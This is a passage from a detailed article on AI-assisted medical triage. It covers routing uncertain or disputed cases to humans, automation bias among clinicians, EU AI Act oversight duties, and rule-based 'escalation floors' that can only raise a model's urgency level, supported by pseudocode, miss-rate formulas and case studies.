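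For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers may catch more severe misses than a random audit, but the models' lower average confidence on those misses does not prove it. Zhu and colleagues compared severe misses with correct answers at all five levels, but routing has to separate them from the other cases the model placed in level 4 or 5. If a model is generally less confident at those two levels, its severe misses may not stand out. A hospital would need to compare the share of severe misses that fall below its confidence threshold with the share of all level 4 and 5 cases that do.

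Withholding a model's uncertain answers can also affect clinicians' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding them reduced the overall harm from excessive reliance on AI but increased false negatives, which in triage are missed emergencies.

### Routing by disagreement between two models

A service could instead run two different models and send a case to a human whenever they disagree. Unlike voting among one model's repeated answers, this can catch an error that the model makes every time.

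Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested the idea on 300 messages from a public medical website. The four labels were self-care, a scheduled visit, clinician review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. If both models gave the same label, the simulated service accepted it. Otherwise, a human read the message, and the researchers assumed this person always chose the correct label.

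The five pairs of models sent between 32.0% and 42.7% of messages to the human. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed most often. The published scores for this pair imply the following outcomes:

| Outcome | All 300 messages | The 26 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the correct label | 97 | 10 |
| Both models gave the same wrong label | 75 | 8 |
| The models disagreed, so a human read the message | 128 | 8 |

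Llama, the more accurate of the two models, gave 148 wrong labels, 73 of which went to the human because the models disagreed. A random sample of 128 messages would have included about 63. Llama missed 15 emergencies, and seven of them went to the human, compared with about six in a random sample. GPT-4o-mini missed ten, and two went to the human, compared with about four in a random sample. The emergency counts are too small to show that reviewing disagreements is worse than reviewing messages at random, but they give little reason to think it is much better.

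The other pairs did not solve the problem, because both models gave the same wrong label to between seven and ten of the 26 emergencies, depending on the pair. Different models often make the same errors, as they did in the test by Srirag and colleagues. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise found that their chatbots ranked the psychiatric vignettes in much the same order of urgency.

Agreement between models is more reliable for some labels than for others. When two models agreed on self-care, they were right between 90.7% and 97.9% of the time, but only about a quarter of the time when they agreed on clinician review within 24 to 48 hours. Zhou and Li therefore suggest that a service might automatically accept self-care labels on which the models agree, with audits, while a human continues to review urgent and emergency labels.

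If messages skipped human review only when both models labelled them self-care, a human would have read the emergencies that GPT-4o-mini and Llama both missed. Neither model placed any emergency more than one level too low, so the missed emergencies were labelled for review within 24 to 48 hours. But the human would have to read between 225 and 253 of the 300 messages, depending on the pair of models. Between one and seven of the accepted self-care labels would still be wrong, though none of those messages would be emergencies.

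The study is limited because two researchers, rather than clinicians, settled the correct labels, and because the models were small or old. Newer models would presumably make fewer errors, but if they learned from similar material, they may still have many of their remaining errors in common.

### When a clinician does look

Human review catches a severe error only if a reviewer sees the message and rejects the model's answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error linked to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice, and in an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A low urgency level can cause either one, since a nurse may read the message and accept the level, or never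 open it because nothing prompted her to.

The most relevant experiments used diagnoses, treatment advice and medical images rather than urgency levels, so their results apply to triage only indirectly. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 invented cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases.

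Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they lost points for bad decisions and learned after each case whether the advice had been right. Triage nurses rarely get such quick feedback. Participants could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected only 16.5% of the correct recommendations and reported less trust in the wrong ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

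Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

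In both experiments, wrong advice was far more common than it should be in a working triage system, so the results are a poor estimate of how often harm would occur. They do not necessarily overstate how likely a nurse would be to accept a particular error. She might see hundreds of sensible urgency levels before the first dangerous one, which would give her more reason to trust the system than the radiologists had after ten mammograms.

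Other studies found less deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time, and AI assistance improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to worsen its effects. The 7% and the 50% measure different things, because the 50% may include nurses and physicians who would have made the same mistake without the wrong advice.

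*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot and did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting its output. This result is reassuring about routine use but is weak evidence about rare errors, because a few copied mistakes would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

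Reviewers can also agree with a wrong level because they would have chosen it themselves. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians first answered, without AI help, a question about a patient with chest pain. The correct answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department, was chosen by 12%, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days and 26% had the patient come back in a week. Some explained that the patient's symptoms had gone away. Many of the improvements after AI assistance came on this question, so AI advice can correct a human's under-triage as well as cause it.

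An audit would be safer if it hid the model's urgency level until the reviewer had chosen one. Otherwise, the reviewer may accept the model's errors, so the audit corrects only some of the few it samples. If an auditor reads 5% of the low-urgency cases and accepts the model's level half the time when it is wrong, the audit corrects, on average, one in 40 of the urgent cases that the model rated too low.

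### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and override or disregard the output. Article 26 requires the hospital or other organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

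These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency triage. It is less clear whether the category covers software that only sorts routine messages to a clinic.

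Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to confirm every triage level. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A hospital could therefore give a trained nurse full authority to override the system and still have no one promptly reading the cases it ranks lowest.

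## How an escalation floor works

An escalation floor is a short piece of ordinary software that checks each case for particular danger signs before the case enters the queue. If it finds one, it raises the case to at least a fixed minimum urgency level. It does not rely on anyone noticing the model's error, which would often happen too late because staff reach the lowest-ranked cases last.

### The rule

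If a higher number means more urgent, the rule is

final level = max(model's level, floor(input))

Here floor(input) is the minimum level that the rules set for this case, and max picks the larger of the two levels. If the model assigns C (level 3) and the minimum is D (level 4), the case gets D. If the model assigns D and the minimum is B, the case stays at D.

A service will usually have several rules, each with its own trigger and level:

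```
function final_level(input):
    level = read_level(model(input))
    if level is missing:
        level = LEVEL_IF_UNREADABLE

    minimum = GLOBAL_MINIMUM
    for each rule in rules:
        if rule.trigger(input):
            minimum = max(minimum, rule.level)

    return max(level, minimum)
```

The last line returns the higher of the two levels, so even a badly written rule can't lower the model's level. A faulty trigger either fails to fire, which leaves the case at the model's level, or fires needlessly, which wastes staff time.

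Adding a rule also cannot lower the urgency level of any case, whereas changing a prompt might. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp service where nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. In the first version, a model identified emergencies using a list of danger signs in its prompt. The team had to rerun a full evaluation before every change to the prompt, in case it made other answers worse.

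Researchers also call escalation floors red-flag rules, escalate-only rules, hard constraints or hard guardrails. Some, including Ramaswamy and colleagues, also use "floor" to mean a scoring standard.

### Prompts, thresholds, human checks and closing rules

The simplest alternative is to put the minimum in the prompt, for example by telling the model to assign D whenever a patient reports signs of a stroke. The model may usually comply, but the instruction only shifts the probabilities of its output.

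*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often models break a required minimum. It tested whether four models adapted their answers to a description of the user's state, such as how focused or steady the person was. Human raters also judged whether the answers met a "safety floor", which no software enforced. In one scripted conversation, the user mentions a headache that has come and gone for several days, then reports weakness on one side of the body and difficulty speaking, which are signs of a stroke. An answer failed if it advised the user to wait, to watch the symptoms overnight or to drive themselves.

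The raters found 13 failures in 360 cases (3.6%). DeepSeek V4 Pro had eight, Claude Sonnet 5 three, Gemini 3.6 Flash two and GPT-5.6 Terra none, out of 90 cases each. One version of the prompt stated that safety and correctness took precedence over everything else, including the user's explicit requests. Six of 72 cases failed with that version, compared with one of 72 when the prompt had no added text. The difference could be chance (p = 0.12), and the longer prompt also contained instructions about the form of the answer, which may have interfered. The stated priority may not have caused the extra failures, but it did not guarantee that answers met the minimum urgency.

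The scenarios also covered subjects such as phishing, so the 3.6% is not an under-triage rate. The test was small and exploratory, and the company that ran it also developed the description of the user's state.

An escalation floor for the stroke conversation would check for weakness on one side together with trouble speaking and, if it found both, show a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, whatever the model had written. A chatbot that answers in prose gives no urgency letter to raise, so the fixed message has to replace the model's answer or at least appear above it.

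A team could also lower the decision threshold, so that the system escalates on weaker evidence. But the decision would still depend on the same score that was too low in the missed emergency. If a model gives D a probability of 2% in a real emergency, lowering the threshold for D from 50% to 10% does not help that patient.

Thresholds on a combined score have another weakness, which is that good values can offset a very bad one. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the score

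*E* = 0.4 × instability + 0.4 × urgency + 0.2 × loss of control margin

and escalates when *E* reaches 0.6. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a patient with the worst possible instability and nothing else wrong scores only 0.4. The designers intended this, because they wanted several signs to be present at once or the deterioration to last. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would escalate this patient, but also one with middling values of 0.5 for both instability and urgency. A floor with the trigger "instability above 0.9" would escalate the first patient and leave the second alone. (Extreme instability without any urgency is unlikely in practice, so the example exaggerates the problem.)

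*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to grading models. Under its rules, good scores in other areas cannot cancel a confirmed breach of a critical safety requirement.

Unlike a floor, a person checking a case can lower its urgency as well as raise it, or may never get to it. Staff also face pressures that software does not. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues pressing triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is crowded, and calls the practice dangerous but not uncommon.

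Finally, some fixed rules lower a case's urgency or close the case. In Zhou and Li's labelling guide, the typical label for symptoms that have already resolved is self-care. That may be reasonable for someone reading the whole message, but as an automatic rule it could miss an urgent case. A service may want closing rules to save work, but it should test them as strictly as the model and apply the escalation floor after them.

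### Kinds of trigger

A seizure can be a trigger by itself, but many symptoms are worrying only in combination with others. In the rules that clinicians wrote for Jagga and colleagues, leg pain during pregnancy counts as an emergency if the leg is also swollen and red, and burning urination counts if there is also a fever. Of the 231 rules, 141 need only one symptom, and 90 also need a second symptom or further detail about the patient.

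These rules decide the case alone, so they are not an escalation floor. A language model translates the message and picks out symptoms from a fixed vocabulary, and the rules then determine whether it is an emergency. If no rule matches, the system does not flag the message, even if a model would have rated it urgent. On 147 test emergencies, this system caught 81.0%, compared with 56.5% for the earlier version in which the model decided. Taking the more urgent of the two results for each message would have caught the same 81.0% plus any emergencies that only the earlier version caught, but it would also have produced both systems' false alarms.

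Vital signs make simple triggers because the software only has to compare a pulse or an oxygen reading with a limit. In an Iranian study cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, 97.8% of the 551 patients whom staff moved up from ESI level 3 to level 2 had a fast pulse or fast breathing. But this is weak evidence of how many urgent patients such a trigger would catch. Abnormal vital signs are a standard reason for moving a patient up, so patients with normal ones would rarely have been in the group. People writing from home also usually have no measurements to give.

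**Patient group.** The same symptom can justify a higher minimum in someone more vulnerable. Reduced fetal movement is an emergency in the Indian rules from the second trimester onward but not in the first. The UK Sepsis Trust's *Sepsis Telephone Triage* (2024) combines several kinds of trigger on its page for children aged 5 to 11. Any one of six signs, including a fit, very fast breathing and a rash that does not fade when pressed, means calling 999, the British emergency number. The page also tells staff to treat the case as red-flag sepsis if the child's immunity is impaired. Software can often take a patient's age or immune status from the medical record, so these triggers don't depend entirely on what the patient remembers to write.

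**Missing data.** A designer can treat a missing decisive fact as a reason for caution, for instance by setting a minimum urgency for anyone with breathing trouble and no oxygen reading. Similarly, when severity was unclear, Zhou and Li's annotators assumed the worst reasonable interpretation, and when two neighboring levels were plausible, they chose the higher one. They therefore typically assigned chest pain of unclear severity to a clinician visit within 24 to 48 hours, or to emergency care if there were red flags. ALLMTS, by contrast, treats any unmentioned symptom as absent.

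The unreadable-output condition concerns the model's answer rather than the patient's message, so the pseudocode handles it before the other rules. If the parser finds no urgency level in the answer, the safe choice is a level at which a person will promptly review the message.

A service can also set a **global minimum**, which applies to every case and needs no trigger. Removing level A, for example, would give every patient at least an appointment. This limits the size of an error, but it doesn't raise the urgency of an emergency assigned to level B or C. Similarly, when the CERTA procedure cannot certify a whole class of decisions, it escalates all of them.

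### Rules that nurses already follow

Triage nurses used minimum urgency levels long before language models existed, and their protocols are an obvious source of triggers. But many of these rules leave room for judgment, and a programmer has to decide how to handle it.

The ESI sets limits for what its fourth version called "danger zone" vital signs. For an adult, the limits are a pulse above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Crossing one does not automatically change the triage level. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues (2005), in *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4*, instructed nurses to "consider" level 2, and the fifth version instructs them to reassess the patient. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* states that the nurse "must consider" level 2, but this still does not require the nurse to assign it.

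In two of the handbook's worked examples, a fixed rule for any pulse above 100 would put both patients at level 2, but judgment keeps one of them at level 3. She is a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102, and her other vital signs are normal. The other patient, a 28-year-old woman, also has abdominal pain, but her last period was eight weeks ago, her pulse is 120, her breathing is fast and her blood pressure is low. She moves to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a pregnancy outside the womb.

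The *Interagency Integrated Triage Tool* is stricter. A child under 12 with high-risk vital signs must either move to a higher triage level or get immediate review by a supervising clinician, so someone sees the child promptly in both cases.

The UK Oncology Nursing Society's *Oncology/Haemato-oncology 24-Hour Triage Toolkit* (2024) is closer in form to an escalation floor. It is for telephone lines that cancer patients call when they feel ill during or after treatment. The nurse grades every symptom green, amber or red, and the highest grade determines the response. A red means the patient needs urgent assessment, and two or more ambers count as a red.

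| Rule | Required response | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ESI: baby up to 28 days old, above 38 °C | At least level 2 | None in the wording |
| ESI: baby of 1 to 3 months, above 38 °C | "Consider" level 2 in the algorithm, but at least level 2 in the chapter on vital signs | Unclear, because the two passages conflict |
| ESI: adult vital signs beyond a limit | Reassess the level | The nurse decides |
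| *Interagency Integrated Triage Tool*: child under 12 with high-risk vital signs | Higher level or immediate review | A choice between two prompt responses |
| UKONS: one red symptom, or two ambers | Urgent face-to-face assessment | The nurse may depart from it and record why |
| UKONS: doubt about whether the caller can give accurate information | Face-to-face assessment | The nurse judges whether there is doubt |

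Only the rule for the youngest babies could go into software unchanged. The UKONS rules are almost as easy to program, but the toolkit lets a practitioner leave a patient at home despite a red result if they document the reason. An escalation floor based on these rules removes that option from the model, but can still let a clinician lower the level after reading the case.

Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, tested three chatbots on 20 invented cases based on the UKONS protocol. The prompts did not mention the protocol and asked only whether the patient could stay at home. All three chatbots recommended urgent assessment for each of the 12 red cases. They made four under-triage errors between them, all on amber cases where they left out a follow-up within 24 hours. A floor limited to red cases would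 have changed nothing in this test, while a floor that set a 24-hour follow-up for every amber case would have corrected all four errors. Twelve red cases are too few to conclude that the chatbots don't need a floor, because a chatbot that misses 22% of such cases would still get all 12 right about 5% of the time.

### A floor that the database enforces

A floor works only if no later step undoes it. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a one-person software project in Kigali, Rwanda, that sorts patients' messages into critical, urgent and routine. Its rules run before the model, and if a message contains a listed term, the case becomes critical whatever the model outputs. To guard against one way the floor could be undone, the database rejects any record in which the rules have lowered a case's urgency. A programmer who introduced such a bug would get an error message instead of silently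 moving patients down the queue.

A constraint that stops rules from lowering a case's urgency can be a single condition, such as `final_level >= model_level`. It does not detect a rule that should have fired but didn't, because the two levels may then be equal, which still satisfies the condition.

The released software comes with an empty list of terms, so the rules currently have no effect. No clinician has validated a list, and Bayizere argues that unvalidated rules would be a new unproven claim instead of a safety net. The empty list does no harm while no patients use the software, but the rules would give no protection to a clinic that deployed it in this state. A service with clinicians available for the work can write and maintain a list. The Indian team's clinicians have added 48 rules since their system went live.

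An earlier version of KinyaMed shows why it matters that a word list can only raise urgency levels. When no model was available, that version set the urgency by matching keywords. In a test, it sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message and recognized only a small minority. Bayizere gives no exact rates because he did not keep the test script. As an escalation floor, the same list would have raised the urgency of the few cases it recognized and left the others to the model.

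Bayizere removed the keyword matcher. If no model is loaded, or the model takes too long, the software now stores nothing and prompts staff to triage the patient themselves. When the model declines to classify a case or its confidence is too low, the case goes between the critical and urgent cases in the queue. Patients never receive a message that their condition can wait, whatever their urgency level.

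KinyaMed is useful as a design, but it is not evidence that floors prevent harm. No clinician has checked its urgency labels, and no health centre has used it.

### The argument for a floor

The case for an escalation floor rests on four premises:

1. The software reliably detects the trigger when it is present.
2. The trigger fires on emergencies that the model misses.
3. The minimum level is high enough for the patient to be seen in time.
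4. Someone acts on the raised level.

The floor keeps the model's mistake from delaying a patient's care if all four conditions hold for that patient, and does not help otherwise.

An escalation floor can easily check a pulse reading, but detecting a symptom that a patient describes in ordinary language is hard. Clinicians working with Jagga and colleagues listed 745 ways patients describe 184 symptoms, in several languages and mixtures of them, but the team still uses a language model to match messages to the list. A trigger that relies on a model this way can fire on a message in one run and not in another.

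The trigger may fire on few of the cases the model misses if the model and the rules both recognize the same textbook cases, so how often it fires on those misses has to be measured.

The floor often has to be the top level. ChatGPT Health and the psychiatric chatbots placed every emergency they missed one level too low, so a floor of C, one level below the top, would have helped none of those patients. It would prevent only larger errors. Setting the floor at the top level catches more misses but also makes every false alarm more burdensome.

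People have to act on the level. A level D result that arrives at night is useless if nobody checks the screen until morning, and someone using a consumer chatbot has to decide for themselves to go to hospital.

### How many misses remain

Let *m* now stand for the model's miss rate, meaning the share of emergencies to which it assigns a level below the top one. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of those misses on which the trigger fires. Suppose that every trigger sets the top level. An emergency then stays missed only if the model misses it and the trigger does not fire:

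remaining miss rate = P(model misses) × P(trigger does not fire, given that the model misses) = *m* × (1 − *c*)

In the invented service, the model misses 10 of 200 emergencies, so *m* is 5%. If the trigger fires on six of those 10, *c* is 60%, and the remaining miss rate is 5% × 0.4 = 2%, or four patients.

Coverage is the share of missed emergencies on which the trigger fires, not the share of all emergencies. Suppose the trigger fires on 150 of the 200 emergencies, or 75%, but on only two of the 10 that the model missed. Coverage is then 20%, and eight patients remain missed. Using 75% in the formula would give 2.5.

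The formula is based on assigned urgency levels, so it holds only if staff act on them in time. If staff respond in time to only 90% of the cases that the floor raises, 60% coverage is effectively 54%, and 2.3% of emergencies still go without timely care because of the model's error.

The first section described a young man with type 1 diabetes whose emergency the model misses in 10% of runs, an invented figure. Suppose the clinic has a rule that gives at least D to anyone with type 1 diabetes who reports both thirst and nausea. The software finds the diabetes in his record and the two symptoms in his message. If the model rates him B, the software calculates max(2, 4) = 4, and the nurse's screen shows him as a D. His risk of a miss falls from 10% to zero because the rule's trigger depends on his record and message, which are the same in every run.

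If he had written only that he felt awful and couldn't stop drinking, the rule would not have fired, because he would not have mentioned feeling sick. He would then have depended entirely on the model.

For a single message and a fixed trigger, coverage is therefore either 0 or 1. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model misses emergency *i*, and *tᵢ* is 1 when the trigger fires on it and 0 when it does not, the coverage for the whole service is

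*c* = Σ *pᵢtᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*

The benefit of a rule that catches an emergency is proportional to how often the model misses that emergency. A rule for an emergency the model misses every time is 100 times as useful as a rule for one it misses once in 100 runs. This is another reason to use test runs to look for consistent errors.

Of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses, 33 were misses, and 28 of those concerned the patient who was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. A rule that assigned D to anyone in that situation would presumably have fired on all 28, giving it 85% coverage and reducing the miss rate from 51.6% to 7.8%. But it is easy to overestimate a rule written after reading the misses. To estimate coverage fairly, a team needs to test its rules on misses that nobody had seen when the rules were written.

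## Cases in which the floor does not fire

When the model misses an emergency, a trigger may also fail to fire because nobody wrote a rule for the problem, the software did not find the symptom in the message, or the patient never mentioned it. The same gap may have caused the model's error, so a floor can fail for the patients who need it.

### Emergencies without a standard sign

In the psychiatric test, the chatbots missed 23 emergencies, and they often justified these ratings by citing the absence of a standard emergency sign. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the explanations case by case. One chatbot assigned C to a parent with severe depression whose three young children had no adequate food or safe supervision, on the grounds that the parent had no active intent to self-harm. Another assigned C to a delirious person with dementia who was refusing food, fluids and essential medicine,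 citing the absence of stroke symptoms or chest pain.

A clinic might well build its triggers from the same signs, such as a suicide plan, violence, chest pain, a seizure or a head injury. Judging by the published case summaries, that list would have fired on three of the 23 misses. In one, a person with a hunting knife had tried to force their way into a neighbor's home. The other two involved the same confused elderly man, who had a head injury and was wandering on a main road on a freezing night. Coverage would be 13%, which would lower the miss rate from 5.5% to 4.8%. If aggression by the person with dementia also counted as violence, the list would have fired on eight misses, or 35%.

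Wider rules could catch more of the misses. In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbots described the person's deterioration or the harm under way and still chose C, so they had found the facts that a wider rule would need. A rule that assigned D to anyone who had eaten or drunk far too little for days would presumably have fired on 15 of the misses (65%). That figure overstates how well the rule would work, because the rule was devised after reading the misses. The rule would also fire on some people who can safely wait a day or two, since poor eating is common in severe depression and eating disorders.

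In three of the misses, the chatbot's text recommended immediate hospital care or an emergency assessment, but its letter was C. Software could check for such contradictions and use the more urgent of the two recommendations, without needing a list of symptoms.

### Fixed rules in an Indian maternal health service

In TRACE, the system that Jagga and colleagues built for their WhatsApp service, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) extracts symptoms, and fixed rules determine whether the case is an emergency. Patients write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters, so the model first translates each message into English. It also extracts context such as the stage of pregnancy, which the rules combine with the patient's record.

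The most informative comparison is with a version called LLM-Rules, in which the model reads the same rules in its prompt and makes the decision itself. The test set contained 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies according to the service's clinicians. The published rates imply these counts:

| System | What decides | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
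| Earlier version | Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| LLM-Rules | Model with the full rules in its prompt | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | Fixed rules | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Nearly all the improvement came from writing the rules down. Taking the decision away from the model did not clearly change the number of emergencies caught, since the gap between 123 and 119 could easily be chance. Jagga and colleagues prefer TRACE because clinicians can trace each mistake to a particular step, even though it costs about 1.5 times as much per message as LLM-Rules.

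TRACE decides cases alone, but the totals allow an estimate of how many of the earlier version's misses its rules would catch as an escalation floor. The earlier version missed 64 emergencies, and TRACE missed 28. Even if all 28 were among the 64, the rules would have fired on the other 36, so they would catch at least 56% of the earlier version's misses. If TRACE's misses were unrelated to the earlier version's, the rules would catch about 81%.

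The totals do not determine the coverage of a floor under LLM-Rules. Coverage would be zero if all 24 of LLM-Rules' misses were among TRACE's 28, and 100% if none were. The two systems used the same rules and translations, so they probably missed many of the same messages. A floor therefore seems likely to add most to a model that does not already have the rules. If the rules are already in the prompt, a floor that repeats them still protects against the model's failures to follow them, but not against gaps in the rules.

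Jagga and colleagues also analyzed four mistakes that TRACE made on a separate set of messages:

| Message | What went wrong | Result | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman reports a blood pressure of 167 | The model found severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy program | Missed emergency | Apply the rule to every pregnancy |
| A woman has completed nine months and the date for her operation has passed | The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy | Missed emergency | Add the symptom and a rule |
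| A woman in her fifth month asks what to do about swelling on the baby's lungs | The model recorded breathing difficulty, as if the mother had it | False alarm | Extract only symptoms the patient reports |
| A woman is still bleeding a month after a cesarean section | The rule fires on any prolonged bleeding after birth | False alarm | Narrow the rule |

Both missed emergencies came from gaps in the rules or the vocabulary, so the floor would probably miss the same messages on every run. Clinicians can fix such gaps in minutes, but only after someone finds the missed message. Jagga and colleagues present the four cases as examples and do not count how many misses had each cause.

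Narrowing the bleeding rule will spare some women a needless trip to hospital, but the rule may no longer fire for a woman who is bleeding dangerously. Adding a rule doesn't carry this risk, so clinicians can safely do it without rerunning a full evaluation. They shouldn't remove rules or add exceptions without rerunning the evaluation.

TRACE went live in June 2026 and has since processed 152,421 messages. Nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before, which is mildly reassuring. But they label messages under time pressure, and their standards may differ from the clinicians'. In the test, clinicians judged 38% of TRACE's alarms false, while nurses have marked only 17.8% as unnecessary in daily use. A different mix of messages could also explain that gap.

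### A missing blood pressure and a missing oxygen reading

Rules based on vital signs don't require interpreting language, but the software still has to handle missing readings. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite triage programs over many rounds and kept the versions that scored best. One of the resulting programs, MIMIC-011, checks four vital signs before it calls the model. If any is beyond its limit, the program assigns ESI level 1, the most urgent, which is in effect an escalation floor set at the top level.

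Each check has a default, the value that the program uses when it has no reading. The four defaults have different effects:

| Reading | Fires if | Default | Effect of a missing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | below 90 | 0 | Fires |
| Pulse | above 130 | 0 | Does not fire |
| Breathing rate | above 30 | 0 | Does not fire |
| Oxygen saturation | below 90% | 100 | Does not fire |

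On hospital records that included vital signs, the program caught 79.8% of level 1 patients, while the best hand-written program in the comparison caught 30.4%. Sviridov and colleagues then ran it on two sets of written cases that had no structured vital signs. The program used 0 for the missing blood pressure, so it treated every patient as having critically low blood pressure and classed all 93 cases as emergencies.

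A fault like this is easy to notice if the test includes patients who are not emergencies. If it includes only emergencies, the program gets a perfect score.

The oxygen default is more dangerous because it gives no sign that a reading is missing. A hypothetical patient has a blood pressure of 120, a pulse of 110 and a breathing rate of 28. His oxygen saturation is 84%, but nobody has measured it. The program uses 100, so none of the four checks fires and the rest of the program determines his urgency. A programmer might stop the false alarms by changing the blood-pressure default from 0 to a normal 120, but a patient with no readings at all would then pass every check.

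Treating "missing" as a third result, separate from normal and abnormal, is safer than using a numerical default. The designer then decides what a missing reading means for each complaint. An unmeasured oxygen level matters for someone with breathing trouble but not for someone with a sprained ankle. Readings that the software cannot parse should be handled the same way. A team can test the fallback by deleting one reading at a time from its test cases and checking that no patient's urgency level falls without a good reason.

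### Fixed rules with consistent errors

Fixed rules also make consistent errors, because the same input always gives the same result. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) tested a Swedish symptom checker that asks patients questions and uses only fixed rules to assign one of five urgency levels. The checker's developers based the rules on the national guideline for telephone triage.

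The cases came from reports to a government inspectorate about telephone triage that had caused or could have caused serious harm. The researchers turned 69 of them into short descriptions. Seven physicians, who did not know where the cases came from, then played each patient and answered the checker's questions. After exclusions, 390 trials remained. The checker assigned the guideline's level in 356 trials, a higher level in 9 and a lower level in 25.

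All 25 under-triage errors came from four cases. Two of these patients needed immediate assessment, and the checker rated one too low in five of the seven trials and the other in six. Because of gaps in its coded medical content, it did not ask certain questions. All 11 of these errors were severe, meaning at least two levels too low, and in one trial the checker told the patient that no assessment was necessary for now. In most of the tests described earlier, language models rated the emergencies they missed only one level too low.

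The remaining 14 errors came from two medically identical cases of children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be early signs of diabetes. The checker rated the urgency too low in all seven trials of each case, although no content was missing. The guideline calls for assessment within a few hours, but the developers had deliberately extended this to 24 hours for patients who deny seven other signs, including vomiting, confusion and weight loss.

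This rule has the same weakness as the chatbots' explanations in the psychiatric test, because it treats the absence of further signs as reassuring. The physicians were also told to deny any symptom the description did not mention, so an incomplete description was enough to lower the child's urgency. Designers of an escalation floor can make a similar mistake by adding exceptions to a trigger. Each exception needs its own evidence that the patients it leaves out can safely wait.

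If nobody has coded a question into a triage route, a deterministic checker omits it for every patient who takes that route. Ilicki and colleagues argue that such a checker, unlike a nurse, never omits a question by mistake, but this is true only of questions that have been coded.

Fixed rules still did well overall. In cases that human triage had got wrong, the checker assigned the top level in 283 of the 294 trials that required it (96%). This is close to a measurement of coverage, but the misses were made by people, and coverage of a model's misses may well be lower. Ilicki and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims in which the main errors in telephone triage were failing to follow the guideline and failing to listen to the caller. A program that always follows the guideline avoids the first error by design. Ilicki and colleagues also excluded cases with extremely atypical symptoms,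 such as a headache in a patient who turned out to be having a heart attack. No rule based on ordinary warning signs would catch such a case, and a language model might well miss it too.

### Crisis alerts that appeared less often for specific plans

ChatGPT Health has a safeguard that resembles an escalation floor. According to Medical Economics, the product is supposed to show a banner for the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. Naming a method usually suggests greater danger, so the banner was less reliable when the risk was likely higher.

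The pattern has more than one possible cause. A word list might include general phrases about wanting to die but not the words someone would use to describe a particular plan. If a model decides when to show the banner, the practical details might lead it to classify the message as something else.

A team can test for this failure without knowing how the trigger works by taking a message on which the alert fires, adding a fact that makes the situation more dangerous, and checking that the alert still fires. A trigger that only requires certain facts to be present should always pass, because the original facts are still in the message. If it fails, either the software no longer detects those facts in the longer message, or the rule contains an exception.

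### Finding the symptom in the text

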